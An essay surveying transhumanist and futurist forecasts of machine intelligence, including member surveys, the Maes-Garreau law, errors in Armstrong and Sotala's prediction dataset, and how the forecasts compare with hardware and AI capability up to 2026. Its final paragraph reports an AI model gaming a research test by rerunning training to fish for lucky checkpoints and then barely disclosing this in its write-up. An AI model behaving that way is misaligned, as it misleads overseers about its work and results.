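
In the FAQ, Bostrom wrote that making sure superintelligence benefits people "may be the most important task our species will ever have to tackle". He wanted computer scientists, philosophers, economists, politicians and many others to think about it well in advance. But when he discussed research money, he gave "a high priority" to gene therapy, stem cells and other medicine that might slow ageing. A reader could reasonably conclude that superintelligence mattered most in the long run and that research on ageing was the better thing to fund now.

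*The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) reprints Bostrom's list of transhumanist values, which also gives machine intelligence a modest place. The core value is the opportunity to explore ways of living beyond the human, which requires security, technical progress and wide access to technology. Ten further values follow from it. The fifth, "getting smarter", covers individuals, groups and the development of machine intelligence. The tenth is saving lives, through life extension, research on ageing and cryonics.

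### Ten statements that most members accepted

The association surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005 and received more than 1,100 replies, about 45% of them from the United States. One aim was to find ten statements that people could use to test whether they were transhumanists. Hughes reports the ten that the most members agreed with, shortened here:

| Statement | Members who agreed |
|---|---|
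| People have a right to use technology to extend their abilities and control their own lives | 95% |
| Openness to new technology works better than trying to ban it | 94% |
| Progress will come from human effort, not divine intervention | 93% |
| It would be good if people could become many times more intelligent | 92% |
| Life gets its meaning from human responsibility, not revelation | 86% |
| Women should have the right to end a pregnancy | 83% |
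| The well-being of all sentient beings matters, including artificial ones | 81% |
| It would be good if people could live for hundreds of years or longer | 80% |
| I would consider uploading if it were the only way to stay conscious | 78% |
| Parents should be able to have cloned children once cloning is safe | 76% |

Two of the ten statements concern minds in machines, and neither predicts when such minds will exist. The statement about sentient beings covers how to treat an artificial mind, and the other is about uploading as something a member might do to avoid dying. The 92% who liked the idea of far greater intelligence were thinking about human intelligence. Hughes counted anyone who agreed with at least half of the statements as probably a transhumanist. A person could meet that threshold without any opinion about artificial intelligence, and 96% of the transhumanists in the survey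 met it.

Many members may have expected intelligent machines soon, even though no such forecast is in the table. The tenth statement had 76% support, so a forecast that 70% of members accepted would not have been included. The table also shows how many members agreed with each statement, not how important they thought it was. Nearly all members might support a right to self-enhancement but find it fairly dull, while a smaller group might be preoccupied with superintelligence. Hughes writes that transhumanists are "nearly unanimous" that machines with self-aware intelligence are possible, but this doesn't show when they expected such machines.

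The answer on uploading looks more distinctive beside the sociologist William Bainbridge's pilot survey, which Hughes also describes. It covered 430 people, about a hundred of them transhumanists. About a third of agnostics and atheists supported the idea of scanning and uploading minds, compared with 10% to 20% of firm believers in God. The association's question made uploading more attractive by presenting it as the only alternative to the end of consciousness, so some of the difference probably comes from the wording.

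### A third expected an upheaval by 2040

The association's next survey, in 2007, did include a date, asking members whether emerging technologies would cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Almost a third said yes, according to *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008). The Extropians' FAQ had predicted the Singularity for 2035, but most members of the larger association did not predict an upheaval even five years after that.

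The question measures belief in machine intelligence imperfectly. A member could answer yes because they expected self-copying assemblers or engineered diseases to cause the upheaval, while someone who expected a superintelligence by 2040 but thought it would improve life gradually and peacefully should have answered no. The word "cataclysmic" may also have put off people who were looking forward to the Singularity.

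Reynolds, writing for an organisation critical of human enhancement, took "cataclysmic" to mean that the change would be harmful. He concluded that a large minority were happy to promote technologies they expected to have terrible results. This is possible, but members might also have read the word as "violent" or "total", or expected the upheaval whatever transhumanists did. Reynolds also noted that only 46% believed humans and posthumans could live together in one society, and inferred that a majority expected serious conflict. That does not follow if some of the other 54% had no opinion.

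The respondents may also have been unrepresentative of the membership. The association had about 3,000 members in 2005, and the earlier surveys drew 1,100 replies, so even if nobody replied twice, the respondents numbered little more than a third of that membership. Enthusiasts are more likely to fill in a questionnaire, which would exaggerate support for nearly everything on it. But the people keenest on machine intelligence may have been missing, because Yudkowsky had announced a separate mailing list for Singularitarians in 1999, and those who joined it may have felt less need of a general transhumanist association.

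### What people thought of their chances in cryonics

None of the ten most popular statements mentions cryonics. *Life Extension Values Clarification Survey Results at 30-April-2008* (2008) asked about it directly, but anyone could answer, and a third of the 2,611 respondents definitely believed in God, so they are better treated as people curious about life extension than as transhumanists. Asked how long they would like to live in youthful good health, 48% chose more than 200 years or no limit. By comparison, 80% of transhumanists liked the idea of living for centuries, though the questions differed.

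Just over 2,000 respondents estimated the chance that anyone already in storage would ever be revived:

| Estimated chance of revival | Respondents | Share of those who gave an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 508 | 25% |
| 0.01% to 3% | 501 | 25% |
| 3% to 10% | 306 | 15% |
| 10% to 50% | 412 | 20% |
| Over 50% | 294 | 15% |

The middle estimate of the chance of revival is about 3%, far below the 85% or more that Ralph Merkle gives for cryonics working. Part of the gap arises because Merkle assumes reasonably good preservation, while the survey asked about everybody in storage at the time. Still, most respondents thought revival was unlikely.

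Fifty-two respondents, or 2%, had made arrangements with a cryonics organisation. Another 141 intended to, and 309 said they would if they could afford it. More than half of all respondents had no desire to sign up.

### Later surveys and changing questions

Surveys from the 2010s cover people who joined after the early period, so they are weak evidence about the Extropians. They do show how easily the wording of a question can change how popular a belief seems.

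*Transhumanists* (Pellissier, 2012) reports a survey paid for by Terasem Movement, an organisation that promotes life extension. The survey had 49 questions and received 818 replies in nine days in July 2012. Asked what they predicted for the next 50 to 100 years, 56.5% of respondents chose accelerating progress followed by a Singularity. Slow progress came second, with 25.8%. Other choices involved expansion into space or extinction, and no option described a world with very intelligent machines but no Singularity.

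The 2012 survey also asked about people's ambitions, which is closer to a ranking than anything in the earlier surveys. Respondents could choose several:

| Ambition | Respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Enhancing the brain | 85.1% |
| Maximising health | 84.8% |
| Radical life extension | 80.4% |
| Immortality | 72.3% |
| Ending war | 68.9% |
| Ending oppressive governments | 68.4% |
| Ending environmental destruction | 61.4% |
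| Ending social inequity | 60.7% |
| Colonising the Moon | 34.8% |

Pellissier's lists of popular and unpopular ambitions do not include building a superintelligence. People who expected a Singularity might have thought of it as something that would happen to them rather than as a personal goal, like a better brain or a longer life. More than half the respondents were under 30, and Pellissier, who was 60, was surprised that people so young cared so much about death.

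Pellissier found respondents through a magazine and through acquaintances with large followings, one of whom had 5,000 Facebook friends, so the sample was not random. Amara Angelica, an editor, declined to post a link because of concerns about privacy and the survey's methods. Many respondents may have had only a loose connection with the movement. When asked which transhumanist they most admired, 45.7% named the physicist Stephen Hawking, who never belonged to it, and 38.8% named Kurzweil.

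A year later, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Hughes directed, surveyed its audience. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, reports that almost half of the respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent. A quarter supported only transhumanism, and about a third supported neither. So among respondents who supported transhumanism, about a third were indifferent or hostile to singularitarianism.

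"Singularitarianism" had a looser meaning in this survey than it did for Yudkowsky, who reserved the name for people actively working towards the Singularity. Hughes found it hard to tell what its supporters had in mind. The statement most closely associated with their support was the earlier one about an abrupt, cataclysmic change, now with a deadline of 2050. Only 52% of singularitarians agreed with it, compared with 31% of other respondents. If singularitarians were almost half of respondents, about 41% of the whole sample agreed.

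| Survey | What respondents predicted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| World Transhumanist Association, 2007 | Abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2040 | almost a third |
| Terasem, 2012 | Accelerating progress, then a Singularity, in the next 50 to 100 years | 56.5% |
| Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, 2013 | Abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050 | roughly 41% |

These figures do not show that belief in a Singularity grew after 2007. Anyone who expected an upheaval by 2040 should also have expected one by 2050, so a later deadline should raise the share even if nobody changed their mind. The 2012 question had a deadline of 2112 and left out the word "cataclysmic". The samples also differed: the first came from members of an association, the second largely from social media, and the last from readers, about a third of whom did not call themselves supporters of transhumanism.

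Hughes also describes people who think a greater-than-human intelligence will suddenly solve everything, making other projects, including human enhancement, pointless. He suggests they may be a minority even among singularitarians. He had political reasons to hope so, because he wanted public policy to guide technology and disliked the idea of waiting for a machine to fix inequality. But the survey gives him some support, since nearly half of the singularitarians would not predict an upheaval by 2050.

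Yudkowsky's influence was much stronger on Less Wrong, an online community about rational thinking that he and Hanson helped to found. Both men also publicly supported cryonics. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*, 47 of the 2,565 respondents had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork. That is 1.8%, about 50,000 times the rate in the world's population, but still a small share of a group that had heard the arguments many times. Respondents who worked with computers were more likely to be interested in cryonics than those who worked in biology or neuroscience. The community's interest in cryonics was also a source of complaint, and 252 people named it as one of their major frustrations with the site.

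## Whether hope shaped the dates

Most transhumanists liked the idea of living for centuries, and a young one who expected a Singularity by 2035 could hope to be alive for it. Critics have therefore suspected that this hope shaped the dates. Some scholars argue that the forecasts retell an old religious story in technical language. A narrower charge is that forecasters place the Singularity just before they expect to die, which anyone can test by comparing the predicted dates with the forecasters' birth years.

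### A religious story in technical language

In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, Crockford (2021) uses "technological millenarianism" for the belief that new technology will bring either a golden age or the destruction of the human race. Robert Geraci, who taught religious studies at Manhattan College, developed the parallel with religion in most detail. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) compared popular robotics books with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Those early believers felt alienated in the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies.

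Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, finds the same pattern in Moravec and Kurzweil. Both see the body as the problem because it learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. In their accounts, a virtual world replaces the new world, a machine running an uploaded mind replaces the purified body, and evolution, rather than God's plan, makes the outcome inevitable. Moravec also expected future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail.

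On this reading, immortality and machine intelligence are parts of a single event that comes soon. Geraci points out that Moravec and Kurzweil expected uploading to become possible just as machines overtook people, because by then researchers would understand the brain well enough to copy it. But Hanson, who was also part of the movement, thought uploads might come long before anyone could write an intelligent program.

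Moravec's forecasts also fit poorly with the idea that hope shaped the dates. According to More, by 1997 Moravec considered both cryonics and uploading pointless. If he had originally chosen an early date so that he could upload himself in time, that reason was gone by then. Yet his 1988 book implied human-level robots by 2038, and his 1999 book moved the date only to 2040. This is only modest evidence, since few people revise a published date just because they have lost one of their motives for it.

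Geraci is more interested in the forecasts' influence than in whether they are true. He does not argue that they are false, and he says his case holds whether or not they are plausible. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one book of this kind. He also describes Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist ideas make it easy to welcome robots into ordinary life and people tell different stories about them. This is good evidence that culture shapes what people hope machines will do, but much weaker evidence about when they expect the machines to arrive. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, applies Geraci's reading to current promises about artificial intelligence.

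James Hughes made a similar diagnosis from inside the movement in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* (Hughes 2008). He compared hopes and fears about technology with historical types of millennialism, and argued that each type has a typical bias, which leads people to exaggerate a danger, play it down or treat the outcome as fated. He classed Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute as "messianic" because they meant to protect humanity by building a godlike machine, which he regarded as magical thinking. But he wanted readers to recognise these biases so that they could separate them from well-grounded estimates of risk, and he objected to dismissing every such warning as hysteria.

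In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) finds three pictures of the posthuman future in mainly American writing on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence from the 1960s onward. Taillandier calls them Promethean, spontaneous and scalar, and each involves a different "liberal" idea of who or what makes history. If that is right, the image of believers waiting for a promised end can't fit all three.

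For *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, Jeffrey (2025) interviewed transhumanists, engineers and scientists to find out how visions of the future affect present decisions and funding, whether or not they come true. Jeffrey closely follows three projects, which involve sensory devices, cyborg experiments and a longevity pill, but not machine intelligence. Still, the approach suggests a motive besides the fear of death, since a forecaster who needs money has a reason to prefer a date close enough to interest a funder.

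### Replies from the movement

Many Singularitarians resented the comparison with religion. In 2012 Wikipedia's article about them included a defence, presumably written by one of them. The writer conceded that the Singularity has something in common with the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to lift believers into heaven. But the writer argued that people would cause the Singularity by natural means, that nobody could be sure how it would turn out, and that believers would get no special treatment.

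Those differences fit some forecasters better than others. Vinge thought the Singularity might not happen and might go badly if it did. Kurzweil held that his trends had continued through wars and depressions, which leaves human choices much less influence over the date.

A forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be right, so people often argue about what else it resembles. Readers did so in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions* (2012). One tried to think of other events that people had, for decades, expected within fifty years, and came up with only flying cars and the Second Coming. Another called this "reference class tennis", meaning that people pick the comparison that gives the answer they already expected, and asked why AI did not belong with space travel or neuroscience. The first reader replied that predictions of space travel had converged as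 engineers developed rockets, and that nothing similar had happened with AI.

Others suggested comparing AI with nuclear fusion, which always seems to be thirty to fifty years away, and with electricity and artificial fertiliser, which brought the abundance people had hoped for. Depending on the comparison, AI can look like a fantasy or like a technology that will fulfil people's hopes.

Transhumanists also attacked the habit of waiting to be saved. Max More criticised passive believers in the Singularity, and Yudkowsky's Singularitarians had to work towards it. This answers the charge of fatalism but not the charge of optimism, because people who work hard on a project often expect to finish it too soon. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* suggests this "planning fallacy" as one reason why people who set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with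 the full range of human abilities, give earlier dates than other AI researchers. It seems a good explanation of Yudkowsky's hope of finishing by 2005 or 2010. He was 20 when he published his plan, so he did not need the machine that soon for his own sake.

A better reply is that anyone can check the arguments. Most of the early analyses that AI Impacts lists rest on hardware trends, and a reader who distrusts Moravec's motives can still examine his figures for the retina. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, was less sure that people's stated reasons determined their dates. When he talked somebody out of one part of their reasoning, their date rarely moved. He suspected that the parts they had discussed might never have produced the date, and said the same could be true of his own forecasts.

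The early forecasts give some support to that suspicion, since their dates for machine intelligence agreed far better than their estimates of the brain's computing power. Forecasters could easily have chosen estimates that produced the dates they hoped for. But Moravec once postponed his date by about forty years because he no longer believed that anyone would pay for the machine, which he would not have done if he simply believed what he wished.

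### The Maes-Garreau law

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Linz called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had noticed that some of her colleagues expected to download their minds into computers. They believed the first superhuman machine would quickly work out how to do it, so they only had to live until somebody built one. Maes collected every public prediction of downloading she could find and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. Rodney Brooks, who described the talk in a book, wrote that the two years matched for every forecaster.

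Maes did not keep her data. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine gathered new predictions, this time of the Singularity, and named a law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. The law, as Kelly stated it in *The Maes-Garreau Point* on The Technium, is that most favourable predictions about future technology will fall within the forecaster's lifetime. In half of his cases, forecasters expected the Singularity before they died, assuming that everybody lives to 100.

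Half falls short of most, and 100 years is a generous lifespan to assume. Kelly's wording is also much looser than Maes's finding. A 25-year-old who expects superintelligence in ten years fits Kelly's law, but his date does not suggest that he hopes to be saved just before he dies. Kelly also had an explanation that does not involve the fear of death, which was that people find it hard to imagine the world after they are gone, so they place whatever they can imagine before that point.

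### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the law on a much larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature for predictions about AI since 1950 and found 257, of which 95 gave some date for human-level machine intelligence. The Singularity Institute, one of the main groups accused of wishful thinking, paid for the work. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction gave a range. If a prediction dated only superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

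Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. If the strict form of the law were true, most of the predicted dates would fall close to the forecaster's expected year of death. Only 12 of them (22%) fell within five years of it. If the dates were spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, 18% would fall in that window, so the predictions hardly cluster there.

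The window may be a slightly unfair test of the law, which concerns only dates just before death. An earlier version of the data covered 37 people and assumed they would live to 80. Nine expected AI in the last ten years of their lives, compared with three in the decade before that and five in the decade after their deaths. This could be weak evidence of the effect, but the numbers are very small, and 19 of the 37 expected to be dead before AI arrived.

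Forecasters' ages provide a cleaner test. If people predicted that machine intelligence would arrive near the end of their own lives, the predicted wait would shrink steadily with age, from about fifty years for a forecaster of 30 to about twenty for one of 60. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero.

AI Impacts adds that a machine of human ability doesn't by itself save anyone from dying, whereas uploading might. The law could therefore hold for uploading, where Maes thought she had found it, and fail for human-level machines. This distinction is hard to apply to transhumanists, because many of them expected human-level machines to make uploading possible soon afterwards.

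Armstrong and Sotala did find another pattern, in which about a third of the predictions placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. This range is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work seem relevant, and they will probably have retired before anyone can call the prediction wrong. Muehlhauser suggests a more innocent reason. When people have no idea how long something will take, less than ten years feels too soon if nobody can see a path to it, and more than fifty feels overconfident unless they can name a particular obstacle.

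Muehlhauser estimated from a chart of forecasts and surveys that the typical predicted date had receded by about a year every year. But sometimes the date moves closer. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave an even chance of machines outperforming people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey held the year before.

### A misread column

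The most quoted result of the 2012 study was that experts and amateurs made the same predictions. Of 62 expert forecasts, 34% gave a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the 33 others. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala used seems to record how each person reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible answer. An expert who gave an argument therefore counted as an amateur. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups.

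Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding with Armstrong about what the data meant. Armstrong then redid the count using four groups drawn up by AI Impacts. The last column here comes from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
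|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

So the groups do differ, and futurists look much more like the people trying to build AGI than like other AI researchers.

The study's comparison with failed predictions is also flawed. Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 forecasts whose dates had passed looked much like the whole collection, and concluded that newer forecasts probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this does not follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed. Half of those six are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all nine.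 Short forecasts are therefore overrepresented among failures, so if the failed forecasts still match the full collection, the newer forecasts must differ from the old ones.

### Why futurists gave early dates

Hope could explain the gap between futurists and other AI researchers, but so could the way people end up in each group. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who already expect AI soon are more likely to make it their field, so people in the field will be too optimistic on average even if hope doesn't affect anyone's beliefs. The same could be true of the Extropians, since someone who thought intelligent machines were 300 years away had less reason to join a mailing list about them.

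People who expect AI early are also more likely to announce their predictions. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about life in 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will include it in their books, so a historian who reads all ten will find only the early dates. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* estimates that people who volunteer a prediction in public give dates roughly ten years earlier than similar people who answer a survey. Nearly all the forecasts that made transhumanism famous were volunteered.

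The groups are also tiny. AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey summaries and other doubtful entries, which left eight by futurists before 2000 and six after. The median date was 2031 for the early group and 2030 or 2031 for the later one. This stability counts in the futurists' favour, because people who always said "twenty years from now" would have moved their date as time passed. However, it may show only that a few people kept to their published dates, or that they read one another. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the recorded forecasts came from three sources, one of which was a "tight-knit group of futurists" that emerged in the 1990s. Forecasts from people who share books and a mailing list are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts.

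### The main forecasters' own lifetimes

The same test is easy to apply to the movement's best-known forecasters. This table uses Sotala's assumption that everybody lives to 80, and the midpoint of any forecast given as a range.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Date predicted | Turns 80 | Predicted date falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1970 | 1993 | 1996 | 3 years before |
| Moravec | 1978 | 1988 | 2028 | 40 years before |
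| Kurzweil | 1990 | 2045 | 2028 | 17 years after |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2017 | 2024 | 7 years before |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2035 | 2059 | 24 years before |
| Moravec | 1999 | 2040 | 2028 | 12 years after |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2029 | 2028 | 1 year after |

Two of the seven dates fall within five years of the forecaster's eightieth birthday, and chance alone would put one or two there. Kurzweil's 2029 fits best and is also the most famous date, so it may have made the law seem truer than it is. In 1990 he had given a range whose middle lay well beyond his probable lifespan. Between the two forecasts he also switched to a calculation from hardware prices, and nobody can tell from his birth year whether hope or the new method changed the date.

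A lifetime test can also fail to detect hope, because people hope for others as well as themselves. Yudkowsky wanted his four grandparents to live to see the Singularity, and they would have needed it decades before he did. Strong hope does not always produce an early date, either. Most members of the World Transhumanist Association liked the idea of a very long life, but only about a third expected a worldwide upheaval by 2040.

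AI Impacts suggests a more direct check, whether people who expect AI to be good for the world also expect it sooner. Yudkowsky's case is a small test of this because he stopped believing that a superintelligence would automatically be kind. By 2004 his Institute had replaced its target of about 2008 with a much vaguer forecast, as we would expect if hope had kept the date close. But 2008 was then only four years away and the Institute had not built the machine, which was reason enough to stop naming a year.

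## How the forecasts compare with events up to 2026

The Singularity Institute stopped naming a year when its target of 2008 drew close. Other forecasters left their dates in print, so we can compare them with events. In this table, "passed" means the latest date the forecaster gave has gone by without the event, and "open" means there is still time for it.

| Forecaster | Year made | Event | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
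|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger | 1964 | Freezing becomes standard care for the dying | about 1969 | Passed |
| Good | 1965 | First ultraintelligent machine | by 2000 | Passed |
| Drexler | 1986 | Assemblers | 1996 to 2036 | Open |
| Merkle | 1989 | Full map of the connections in a human brain | "a few decades" | Too vague |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | Informed people agree that a computer has passed the Turing test | 2020 to 2070 | Open |
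| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Moravec | 1993 | General-purpose robots with a reptile's abilities, then a mammal's | 2000 to 2010, then the 2010s | Passed |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Fastest supercomputer matches the brain | 2004 to 2024 | Met |
| Hibbert and colleagues | 1998 | Singularity, as the peak of technical progress | about 2035 | Open |
| Moravec | 1999 | Human-level machines | by 2040 | Open |
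| Kurzweil | 1999 and later | $1,000 computer matches the brain | about 2020 | Passed |
| Kurzweil | 1999 and later | Human-level machine intelligence, including a passed Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | Artificial intelligence, without special effort | 2020 | Passed |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | Nanotechnology | by 2020 | Passed |
| Bostrom | 2003 | First assembler, as a common guess | 2008 to 2028 | Open |

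Good's forecast is the clearest failure among those about machine intelligence. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine, one that surpasses people in every intellectual activity, would be built by 2000. A single failure can't refute a claim that something is "more probable than not", but there is still no such machine 26 years after his deadline.

Most of these forecasts are still open only because their dates haven't arrived, which doesn't make them successes. Vinge's forecast has a little over four years left to run and Kurzweil's about three. It may not be possible to judge the FAQ's forecast of a Singularity even in 2035, because people can recognise a peak in the rate of progress only after progress has slowed.

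A forecast with a single date also combines several predictions that can fail separately. Computers had to become powerful enough, programs had to become capable enough to use them, and society then had to change.

### Computing power

The hardware forecasts did well. Bostrom started from a supercomputer that performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second in December 1997. According to More, the best supercomputers performed almost 2 × 10¹⁸ by the end of 2024. That is about 20 doublings in 27 years, or one every sixteen months. Bostrom had assumed a doubling every twelve to eighteen months and had trusted the trend only until 2012. The fastest machine reached even his higher estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain within the range of dates he gave.

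Cheap computers also reached Moravec's estimate on time. A graphics card that sold for about $1,000 in 2025 could perform more than 10¹⁴ simple operations a second, passing his figure for the brain in the decade he predicted. This count is generous because it uses the card's top speed on 16-bit numbers and omits the price of the rest of the computer. By the FAQ's measure, a hundred such cards handle about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ bits a second, so the hardware the Extropians forecast arrived roughly five years early.

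Kurzweil's forecast required $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second by about 2020, and the 2025 card was still about 200 times too slow. He started from $2,000 worth of chips in 1997 and assumed that computing power per dollar would double every twelve months. Between those chips and the 2025 card, it doubled about every twenty months. If that pace continues, $1,000 will buy the computing power he forecast in about 2038.

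### What the machines can do

Ability came later than raw power and then grew very quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a given model fails half the time. The newsletter Import AI (2026) collected these results:

| Year | Model | Length of task it completes half the time |
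|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| early 2026 | Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The increase from 30 seconds to 12 hours is ten and a half doublings in less than four years, or about one every four months. METR (2026) had earlier measured a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. No early transhumanist drew a curve like this for machine ability; they had curves for hardware and guessed at what the machines would be able to do.

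METR's trend is more reliable than its task lengths. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

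Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for them hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. The jump from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If so, the gain of 2025 was more impressive than it looks, because the tenfold gain of 2024 was easier.

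A more serious doubt is whether test results carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. An extrapolation from the tests suggested that by September 2026 a model should complete tasks 26.7 hours long 80% of the time. By Naam's ratios, the real figure was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Some of this very large gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam takes up.

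Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. By that test, human-level machine intelligence had not arrived.

Machines are nonetheless far beyond people at some of this work. At the end of 2024 More wrote that AI was "not very good at doing math". Within two years it had proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for generations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a computer can check each answer in mathematics and programming, so developers can reward a model for correct answers many thousands of times. They can't easily do that where success is ill-defined or takes years to confirm, as with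 choosing a research direction.

METR's November 2026 update included work of that second kind. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks relevant to AI research. METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

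In 1990, Kurzweil predicted that there would be early, disputed reports of a machine passing the Turing test, and this forecast has held up well. The best-known report came in 2014, a few years later than he expected, when a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced a third of the judges in five-minute chats that it was human. He allowed until 2070 for every informed person to agree that a machine had passed, and that has not happened.

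### What Moravec got right about computing power

Moravec told McCarthy in the 1970s that the field lacked computing power, while McCarthy thought it lacked ideas. Today's systems support Moravec's view more than McCarthy's. They use deep learning, in which a network with many layers adjusts itself to fit examples. Researchers had the basic training method by the 1980s, but it could do little of what it does now until they had far faster chips and more examples. In 1998 Bostrom concluded that the same method scaled badly.

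Faster hardware also turned out to help with problems limited by knowledge, because a large enough network can acquire knowledge from text. Hanson had objected that faster machines would do little for such problems.

Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second for the brain implies about 10²³ operations in thirty years. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, took about three times as many to train, and it could write fluent paragraphs but not hold down a job. Bostrom's upper figure of 10¹⁷ a second gives about 10²⁶ operations over the same period, roughly 300 times what GPT-3's training took. Moravec's figure therefore looks too low, unless the brain learns far more efficiently than GPT-3 did.

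Moravec was also wrong about who would pay. He doubted that anyone would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person. Companies now spend much more than $20 million on training a single model, because they can then run copies of it for millions of customers. In 1974 he had imagined an effort on the scale of Apollo, which was closer to what happened.

### Where his order of abilities failed

Moravec expected robots to reason and use language only in the 2030s, after they had mastered an animal's abilities, but language and mathematics came first. At the end of 2024, More reported several million factory robots, machines that dust floors, and the first humanoid prototypes. None of these is the general-purpose household robot that Moravec expected by 2010. AI's strengths, More remarks, are the opposite of what most people, including experts, had expected.

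Moravec noticed that computers reasoned far better than robots handled blocks, and that observation fits 2026 very well. But he wrongly concluded from it that engineers must build an animal's abilities first and then add reasoning on top of them.

Language models could learn to reason without handling physical objects because people had already written down an enormous amount of reasoning. Moravec had accused McCarthy's school of trying to copy the conscious surface of thought, and text is about as close to that surface as one can get. But language models find their own rules, while McCarthy's followers wrote theirs by hand.

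Driverless cars are a partial exception to the failure. Prisco counts commercial services such as Waymo among the wonders that he and More both acknowledge, and driving depends on sight and movement rather than on writing. A car still has an easier job than a household robot, because it travels on marked roads and only has to avoid objects, while a robot in a kitchen has to handle nearly all of them.

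Bostrom and Kurzweil were right that software would follow hardware, but they and Good were mostly wrong to expect it to come from brain science. Engineers borrowed the loose idea of connected cells from neuroscience and found most of the rest by experiment.

### Machines that help to build machines

AI companies now use AI to develop AI, so people can look for early signs of Good's intelligence explosion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether an AI could make a research discovery by itself. Epoch chose a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then gave two models that had never seen the method 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent something as good.

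GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for its method's slow training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its final write-up.

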